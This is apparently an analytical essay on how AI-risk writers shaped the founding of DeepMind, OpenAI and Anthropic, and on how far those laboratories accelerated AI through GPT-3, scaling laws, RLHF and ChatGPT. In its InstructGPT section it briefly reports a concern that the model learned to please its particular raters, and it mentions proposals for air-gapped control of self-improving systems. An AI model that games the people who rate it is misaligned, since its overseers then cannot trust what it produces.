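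This record is evidence that Hassabis was sincere, because a founder who only wanted to look responsible would probably not have fought his own employer in private for three years. It is also evidence against trusting such an arrangement, because once the founders had sold the company, they could threaten to leave but could not take its laboratory, computers or programs with them.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have had scientists build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where they could criticise one another's ideas and test each step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime people would have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He blames the commercial success of chatbots for leading instead to what he calls perhaps the most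 ferocious competition there has ever been, alongside a contest between the United States and China. He says the companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, because whoever takes longer to make a system safe falls behind whoever releases it first. He wants governments to step in with rules that can change quickly.

His enthusiasm for a ten-year delay is hard to reconcile with his objection to a pause. He refused to sign the 2023 letter that asked for one, telling Mallaby that only the signatories would stop. Even if everybody stopped for ten years, he argued, chips would keep improving, and a gifted amateur could then build at home what had once needed a data centre. The same argument applies to his CERN plan. Chips would keep getting cheaper while scientists worked slowly in Geneva, so the plan would be safe only if somebody also prevented everyone else from building AGI. If governments could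 do that, they could probably enforce a pause too.

Hassabis told Mallaby, in TBPN Digest's paraphrase, that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as a steward of it. He stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that nobody forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in running a technology company. One Google executive said people inside the company felt the change would help it develop AI faster.

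### DeepMind without the risk writers

Hassabis and Legg would almost certainly have aimed at AGI even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing. Hassabis got the ambition from science fiction and neuroscience, and Legg got it from Goertzel, Kurzweil and his teachers in Switzerland. I. J. Good and other early enthusiasts had already made the goal imaginable, and neither founder says he started because he feared a careless rival. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's warning probably made Legg more anxious about how people would build AGI, and it led to the conditions DeepMind set for its sale to Google.

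They would probably still have founded something together, though the evidence for this is thinner. They worked in the same building and shared an unusual goal. But Hassabis's claim that he would have carried on in academia does not show that there would have been a company. A university group with a few students would have found it much harder to hire dozens of researchers or to interest Google.

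The early writers had their greatest influence on DeepMind's funding. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and accounts of the Summit support this. Thiel might have found DeepMind another way, since his firm, Founders Fund, also joined a $15 million investment in Vicarious, another AGI company, around 2012. But by then he had been supporting Yudkowsky's institute for years, so his interest in AGI companies may have come partly from the people who warned about them.

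Without that first investment, the founders might have had to wait two or three years for funding. By late 2012 Thiel himself thought AI was too mainstream, and in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, who dismisses talk of doom, joined a $40 million round for Vicarious. By then a team as talented as Hassabis and Legg's could surely have found a backer who had never heard of Friendly AI. But it would have had no results on Pong or other Atari games to show, and it would have been hiring against Google and Facebook when they were competing hardest for researchers.

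In 2010 DeepMind needed a rich investor who already believed in AGI, and it could have found one at a conference with no warnings on its programme. Ray Kurzweil, who was far more optimistic about AI than Yudkowsky, had also helped to start the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky seems to have mattered to DeepMind's funding more because he knew Peter Thiel than because he had warned about AI.

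## What moved the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike DeepMind's founders, OpenAI's founders had a rival to overtake, because by 2015 Google owned DeepMind and was spending more on AI research than almost anyone. Their thinking is also much better documented. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made public dozens of emails and notes that the founders had written years before any of them was preparing for a trial.

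### Altman's change of plan

Early in 2015 Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, wrote two blog posts about superhuman machines. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he explains that such a machine could kill everyone without malice. It might need resources that people depend on, and remove people much as someone washing their hands removes bacteria. He calls Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) the best thing he has seen on the subject.

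In part 2 of *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong user's later reprint of both posts, Altman asks governments to regulate AI. He proposes that companies regularly show officials what their systems can do. Beyond a certain level, companies might have to work on computers with no outside connection, and a person might have to approve each step of a program's self-improvement.

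Altman also wanted a rule requiring the first superhuman machine to watch for others like it, take no action against them, and otherwise "have no effect on the world". Bostrom hoped that the first superintelligence would end the other existential risks, but a machine that obeyed Altman's rule could not have ended any. Altman agreed that such a machine might solve many serious problems, but he did not think this was "the default case". So he accepted the danger claim but gave little weight to the remedy claim. He still thought the first machine would matter a great deal, and he wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys".

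At the end, Altman thanks several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, who was then a researcher at Baidu. This is better evidence of influence than a shared party or mailing list, because it shows that Altman was asking them to comment on his views on this subject months before OpenAI existed.

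On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk the email that Ngo treats as his central example. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of exhibits from the lawsuit, gives the full text. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, somebody other than Google should do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the fifty best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

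Altman's reasoning takes three sentences and leaves out a lot. He doesn't explain why Google would be worse than anyone else. He also considers only whether people can stop AI altogether, although a few months earlier he had published a plan for slowing down the people he trusted least. In the email he still promises to "aggressively support" regulation. But on 24 June he told Musk that a letter they had discussed, asking for regulation, should wait until the laboratory was under way. He also suspected that more people would support the letter once it was public. Waiting may have been a sensible tactic, but it put building AI ahead of calling for regulation.

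In the June email, Altman also wrote that he wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest version of the future. He proposed that five people govern the foundation that owned the technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was also Open Philanthropy's main funder. They would use it "for the good of the world", and where that was unclear, "the 5 of us would decide". Altman was trusting himself and the four others to use the technology well. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

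Altman was also an investor, and he did not hide it. Within two weeks of the May email, he joked at a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, adds that in the same interview Altman wanted the American government to spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research. But his job was to spot important companies early, so he would have found AGI attractive even if Bostrom had never written about it.

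### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk first responded to the warning by paying for safety research. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and risk writers, where Musk met many of the people in this dispute, including Bostrom, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, the AlexNet co-author who later helped found OpenAI. He gave the institute $10 million for research grants. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford then had budgets of about $1 million a year each, so the gift would have covered both budgets for about five years.

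This is what someone should do if they believe that AGI is dangerous and inevitable but have little faith in their own ability to build it. By November, however, Musk was promising far more to a laboratory of his own. He told the others to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and said he would cover any shortfall.

Testifying in court in 2026, Musk attributed the change to a quarrel with Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for minding. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that nothing counterbalanced it (The Philadelphia Inquirer,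 2026).

The quarrel between Musk and Page seems to have happened, since other guests at the party reportedly heard it. But a reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. OpenAI didn't begin until the end of 2015, which makes it less likely that the quarrel prompted its founding. Another reader suspects that if Page had been more tactful, Musk would have found some other fault in whoever was ahead, because people like Musk want to do the most important thing there is and believe they would do it better than anyone else.

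In his emails from the time, Musk gave a different reason, his fear of Hassabis's company, DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that its chance of success would pass 10% within two or three years. Musk evidently took Hassabis's hope for a single laboratory working on behalf of everyone as a plan to create a world ruler.

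Musk's two complaints call for different solutions. If Google's leaders don't care whether people survive, somebody more careful needs to build AI first. But if the problem is that one company will hold all the power, several companies need to build it, and how careful each one is matters less. OpenAI's founders treated the two complaints as one. In their opening announcement, which Slate Star Codex quoted at the time, they said they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which is quite different from Yudkowsky's plan for a single careful team.

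OpenAI's founders were also less committed to openness than the announcement suggested. In January 2016, after someone sent Musk a Slate Star Codex post criticizing the plan, Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

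Recruitment took up much of the OpenAI founders' attention. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and he wanted to raise each salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he told Musk that the recruits felt great and said DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were badly outgunned but had right on their side. That conviction made it easier to compete hard, and Musk was soon asking for "a high sense of urgency".

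Altman testified that he nearly didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A similar laboratory would have been much harder to start without Musk. He supplied most of the cash in the early years, and some of the first researchers joined partly because he was involved. His motives therefore matter more than anyone else's in explaining why OpenAI began when it did. His $10 million gift suggests that the fear was real, since it gave him no control, but after that he usually preferred remedies that put him in charge.

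### Control and money in the court record

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May after two hours, but did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore does not show whose account of the founding is right. The exhibits are more useful, especially those from 2017, when the founders realised they would need much more money than donors were likely to give.

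That July, Sutskever wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", which is almost exactly Yudkowsky's first-mover claim. In September he, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed turning the laboratory into a company. In the call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever suggests describing the mission as "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, Bostrom's term, and "friendly" is Yudkowsky's. Sutskever was discussing corporate structure with two people who already agreed with him, so he had little reason to use this language for show. The notes are unusually direct evidence of how he thought about the mission in 2017, but they don't show what made him leave Google in 2015.

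The negotiations broke down over who would control the company. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his share of the votes to shrink as the board grew. OpenAI, which published its account as the defendant, also says he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to set up a company that would let Musk become a dictator instead. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and added, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later.

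Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was that no single person should control AGI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The 2017 letter is evidence that Brockman and Sutskever shared this concern, and Altman's 2015 proposal divided control among five people. The founders had started the laboratory because they did not trust Hassabis with AGI, but the letter shows that within two years two of them did not trust Musk with it either and were unsure about Altman.

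Money is easiest to see as a motive in Brockman's case. In private notes from 2017, quoted in the judge's order that sent the case to trial, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). In his deposition he agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but said that it "definitely mattered" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026). He and Sutskever had already written in their letter that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years.

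All of this dates from 2017, and it explains the move towards a for-profit company much better than it explains the founding. In early 2016 members of the founding team were earning $275,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator. Brockman noted that one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The stock might have become valuable, but someone who mainly wanted to get rich would probably have taken Facebook's offer.

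Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. But he later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is a for-profit business, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports. The private notes suggest that Brockman had seen a similar gap between Musk's words and actions years before. He wondered why Musk was still saving his money for Mars if he really believed AGI would come first and change everything.

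### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned late AGI development could become a race without time for proper safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

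This fits the danger-and-remedy argument better than almost anything else the company did. If the goal is for careful people to build AGI first, it should not matter which careful people do it. A company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to raise the subject.

But the promise required nothing of OpenAI until another developer was about to win, and it left OpenAI to judge whether that developer was careful enough. In the terms used earlier, the promise applies when *c*, the risk if other developers lead, is close to *k*, the risk if the company itself leads, and each company estimates both numbers for itself. In 2018 the rival most likely to win was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had started the company mainly because they did not trust DeepMind. They would have had to change their minds about DeepMind before the promise could take effect.

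The promise could have worked if several laboratories had made it and agreed on who would check the claims. Instead, people at OpenAI who thought they could be more careful left to found Anthropic, the next important laboratory, and OpenAI competed with them.

### Altman on Yudkowsky's influence

On 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in Smoking Robot, *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

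Critics quote this post more than any other evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky had been predicting for months that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone. According to NewsBusters, Bloomberg thought Altman's remarks looked like "rubbing salt in a wound" and might be trolling. Altman and Yudkowsky hardly knew each other, and two months earlier Yudkowsky had said that, as far as he remembered, they had never met.

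Altman also had something to gain from crediting Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky helped start OpenAI, he shares responsibility for what it does, and his attacks on it look a little ridiculous. Nor was Altman making an embarrassing admission, which people often find more credible. He was proud of speeding up AGI and was pretending to thank his fiercest critic for the help.

Accounts of the 2010 Singularity Summit support his remark about DeepMind's funding. He had less direct knowledge of that than of his own decision, so getting it right counts in his favour. His opinion that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is hard to take literally, given what Hinton, Sutskever and the inventors of the transformer did.

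The documents from 2015 point mostly to Bostrom as an influence on OpenAI's founders. Altman recommended Bostrom's book, and a reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* says that both Altman and Musk had read it and met Bostrom by the end of that year. The emails in which Altman proposed the laboratory do not mention Yudkowsky. But Bostrom had been discussing these ideas with Yudkowsky for well over a decade, and Muehlhauser, who commented on Altman's drafts, worked with Yudkowsky every day. Without Yudkowsky, Altman might well have encountered much less of this material.

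Altman also already had his own interest in AI. He had worked in Stanford's AI laboratory as a student, and in a 2015 post he recalled an adviser's excitement at the idea that intelligence might come down to one algorithm. So the 2023 post is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas were on Altman's mind when he started OpenAI, but it does little to show that he would have done something else without them.

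### The people who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Others followed over the next few months, including his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counts seven former leaders of OpenAI among Anthropic's founders.

Anthropic's founders said they wanted to put safety first when they left OpenAI. Amodei has since explained that the group shared two beliefs, that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that making them bigger would not by itself make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision when you could take people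 you trusted and pursue your own.

Amodei gave this account four years later, when he was running a competitor. In its favor, it is less flattering than the popular story, in which people of principle walked out over money. It attributes the split almost entirely to a lack of trust. Amodei and Altman apparently agreed that AGI was dangerous, coming, and worth building, but they disagreed about whether Altman was the right person to lead the work.

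Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round, in May 2021, mainly from individuals who did not need a quick return. Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader who was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors and later went to prison for fraud, led a second round of $580 million. So two of Anthropic's main early funders had come to AI through Yudkowsky's essays or effective altruism.

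The founders also had personal links to the movement. Dario and Daniela Amodei were very close to Karnofsky, who later joined the company. Anthropic's leaders have mostly avoided the movement's label, and Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with it, but the source of the company's money matters more here. Investors who feared AGI funded Anthropic through its first years, when it had no product on sale, and ordinary venture capitalists might not have accepted that so readily. The early writers had helped to persuade Anthropic's rich backer of the danger, whereas for DeepMind they had provided an introduction to a rich man with mixed motives.

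### "Moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, a critic who doubts that anyone will ever be able to control AGI, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, meaning that they repeatedly chose the course that sped AI up and then gave safety as the reason. He focuses on eight people who worked at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic, and he takes much of his evidence from Karen Hao's history.

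Amodei's account starts with safety research. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and several colleagues published a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of what it does. They used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something less like a toy, and in 2019 he told Hao that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". No such model existed, so he worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, to train bigger versions.

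The second of these models, GPT-2, worried OpenAI enough that it delayed the full release. Amodei argued that the danger was a reason to go faster. He wanted OpenAI to make its language models bigger as quickly as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to work on safety while it was ahead of competitors. He proposed training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when an experiment using a few dozen chips was still considered large. Some colleagues asked for a more gradual approach, which they thought would be more predictable. OpenAI went with Amodei's plan and promoted him.

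So far the group's actions fit the danger-and-remedy argument, but it also published what it learned. In January 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, with McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and others, released formulas for how models improve with size, and a paper on GPT-3 followed the same year. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic, and by Ellen's count most of its founders had worked on the January paper. Ellen asks why people who wanted a lead over their competitors would tell them how to catch up.

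That seems to me the best question in the whole critique, and no appeal to safety answers it very well.

 

A laboratory that wanted only a head start would have kept the formulas to itself. Publishing them fits other motives better, such as scientific curiosity, the credit researchers get for being first, and OpenAI's need to impress potential hires.

There are reasonable replies to other parts of the case. Ellen himself notes that Sutskever officially directed the work on bigger models, and that Radford and others made no particular claim to be doing safety research. In Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted publicity, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. OpenAI might well have trained something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps later or smaller. Christiano has defended RLHF on similar grounds, arguing that others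 would soon have adopted something like it, and that alignment researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study harder problems.

Ellen also says his post is not a balanced analysis. Since he doubts that anyone can make AGI safe, hardly any discovery about safety could justify the speed-up to him. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but possible would have to weigh what the group learned from large models against the time it took from everyone else. His charge is also about what the researchers did "in effect", which doesn't show their motives. A sincere safety researcher who believed they could learn only from large models would have trained the same ones as an ambitious researcher.

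### The five claims and the other motives

The founders of the two companies did not rely on the same parts of the argument.

| Claim | OpenAI's founders | Anthropic's founders | Other motives for the same acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Stated publicly in 2015. They planned to give the board a veto over releasing dangerous technology. | Stated, and acted on when they held back the first Claude. | Wanting to look responsible |
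| Remedy | Altman doubted it in 2015. Sutskever came close to it in 2017. | Stated as a hope, but not as the main reason for the company. | Curiosity about what AGI could discover |
| Inevitability | Stated in Altman's first email to Musk, and acted on at once. | Stated and acted on. | A business opportunity |
| First-mover advantage | Stated by Altman and Sutskever, and acted on in the competition with DeepMind. | Acted on at OpenAI, where Amodei wanted a lead. Less prominent at Anthropic. | Rivalry |
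| Trust in their own care | Acted on in the plan for five people to decide. They soon lost trust in one another. | Stated and acted on when they left OpenAI. | Wanting to be in charge |

Curiosity is less well documented as a motive than money or rivalry, because scientists seldom feel they have to defend it. Sutskever expresses it throughout an email of July 2017. He compares a laboratory without enough computing power to physicists whose particle accelerator is too small to show them how the universe works, and he lists what he wants to find out, including how to build a system that is itself curious. Curiosity explains why he worked on AI, but it does little to explain why he left Google, where he could have pursued the same questions and was offered a great deal of money to stay.

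The same goes for Amodei in 2020. He gave up a senior job, a famous result and access to one of the largest computers in the field for a company with no product. Concern about how OpenAI would handle AGI would explain this well, but so would a wish to run things himself. One can compare the public statements of OpenAI's founders with their private letters, but there is no comparable collection for Anthropic's founders because nobody has sued them over how their company began.

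## How far these laboratories sped AI up

A founder who races to build AI out of fear can still have little effect on its pace. The people in this dispute sped AI up only if they did something sooner than others would have, so their effect depends on what their rivals had at the time. The main episodes took place between 2017 and 2022, mostly at OpenAI. People there who worried about AGI helped build the first very large language model, developed the method that made such models pleasant to use, and worked on the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

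### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, fifteen months later, had 175 billion. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, this was ten times as many as any earlier language model had, leaving aside "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

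Other companies were building bigger models too. Google's BERT started what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" in 2018. The largest version of Google's T5 had 11 billion parameters, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020. The record had grown about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. At that rate, another company would have reached GPT-3's size around the beginning of 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. This estimate is crude, because each step cost far more than the last and companies might have stopped paying. Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, but by then its researchers could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3.

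Amodei pushed hardest for the jump in size, and safety was a large part of his argument. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Amodei also seems to have wanted a bigger lead over China. Among the safety researchers, Christiano says he did not support scaling up GPT-2, but Geoffrey Irving, who ran the work on training language models with human feedback, was in favour. Irving recalled in Mallaby's biography of Hassabis that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

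OpenAI's researchers had good reason to expect this to work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the smallest with under a thousand parameters and the largest about as big as GPT-2. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. If data and computing power are plentiful, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters follows

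*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076,

where *N*₀ is a constant. Doubling the size lowers the loss by about 5%. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should lower it by about 30%. The team also worked out how to spend a bigger budget. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3, although DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that data deserved a much larger share.

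Such formulas help anyone who has to approve an expensive project, because they use a few cheap experiments to predict roughly how well a huge model will score. Baidu's researchers had found a similar pattern earlier, but OpenAI tested it over a far wider range, on the design everyone was adopting, and then paid to build a huge model. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to make academic researchers take AGI seriously. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, but has withdrawn that criticism because of new evidence. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and the paper describes Amodei's part as guidance.

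GPT-3 impressed researchers more than it did their bosses. Karen Hao reports that Jeff Dean urged Google's research staff to pool their computers and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources and had to scrape together their own. The big Chinese companies added large language models to their existing research without dropping anything else. Google was less passive than Hao's account suggests. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, which shows that it was able and willing to build very large models before ChatGPT, though it started after OpenAI had shown that larger models worked better.

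### From backflips to InstructGPT

RLHF began as a safety project, and Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He gives the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post that defends the work. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the method with artificial feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. They tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Legg and two DeepMind colleagues co-authored the resulting paper, so OpenAI's main rival had the method from the beginning.

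Christiano thought language models were the most important place to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A first attempt in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, did not look good enough to pursue. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project on language models a year later. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for OpenAI's products.

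Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other requests, and a second model learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from what it would have produced before this step.

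Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo uses this result against Christiano, who thinks that imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already been trained by imitation, but this seems to be a mistake, because the paper compares the small InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3. The chart he cites includes a large model trained by imitation only as the baseline for all the others.

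Another figure in the paper supports Ngo better. Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to that imitation-trained model about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Imitation had already improved on GPT-3, even when GPT-3 got carefully written instructions. So RLHF made a real difference, but OpenAI could have had a noticeably better assistant than GPT-3 without it. Ngo also cites researcher Beth Barnes's warning that the model had probably learned to please the particular people who rated it. The worry is reasonable, but contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

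The last stage of InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They present this as good news for alignment, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that is cheap and improves the product. Critics can use the same numbers to argue that safety researchers gave OpenAI a large commercial improvement that would otherwise have required far bigger models.

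Somebody else would probably have found a way to train language models using human feedback as a reward. Translation researchers had used feedback this way before OpenAI applied the method to language models, and others soon did so for dialogue. But the teams that first made it work on very large models, at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all included people from the same small group.

### Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind

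In 2019 DeepMind was far behind on language. Ngo worked there at the time, and the only language research he remembers took place inside game-like virtual worlds. A secretive team Legg had founded was building one of these worlds, called Gaia, in which simulated creatures would hunt and eat one another and perhaps evolve intelligence. Ngo does not think anything came of it. Hassabis and other senior scientists believed that an AI needed some experience of a world to understand words, and they paid little attention to GPT-2.

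Irving arrived that October. He rewrote a paper from his time at OpenAI for his new colleagues. "Language Is Enough" argued that text already contains what people have learned from the world. In Mallaby's account, quoted by Ngo, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not say this openly, but he told DeepMind it needed to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because the method "seemed too easy".

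This is the clearest case of one worried person spreading the race from one laboratory to another, though it is harder to say how much time Irving saved DeepMind. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and DeepMind would have done so without Irving. He probably saved it some months and gave it a good idea of what to build. DeepMind also kept both models from the public, so they put less pressure on competitors than a product would have.

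Ngo argues that although researchers at OpenAI often defended their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, the people most likely to do so were a team like Irving's, whose members worried about AGI and could offer the same excuse. Agreeing to wait would have been easier for these few dozen people, many of whom knew each other, than for two hostile companies. But they could not have stopped Google's other researchers, who were building their own large language models.

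### ChatGPT and what Google held back

In 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet before it answered. Ngo, who had just joined OpenAI, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared mainly about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

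OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer app in history, according to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Google could have released a chatbot sooner than it did. It announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's executives told staff that a company of its size risked more damage to its reputation if a chatbot gave wrong answers. But within months Google gave up that restraint and opened its chatbot Bard in March 2023. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain the following month. Hao writes that Zuckerberg came to regret staying out of the race and then committed Meta fully to it, and that Chinese investors began paying for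 enormous models only once they had seen from ChatGPT how to earn the money back.

According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

ChatGPT's release doesn't account for all of this money. Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, came in January 2023, but the press had been reporting the negotiations since October. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a much stronger model was coming anyway. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. This suggests that the public would have discovered chatbots in 2023 even if OpenAI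 had not released ChatGPT.

This evidence shows that the ChatGPT release may have brought events forward by only a few months. But GPT-4 was also an OpenAI model, and Microsoft was funding OpenAI, so the evidence doesn't show how things would have gone without OpenAI.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano's post and the argument beneath it contain the most careful public attempt to estimate how far these laboratories sped AI up. He thinks RLHF did little to make AI more profitable when he worked on it. In a footnote added much later, his wild guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which would have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

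Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, could not understand how anyone could believe this just after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for years without causing a comparable stir. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that effect.

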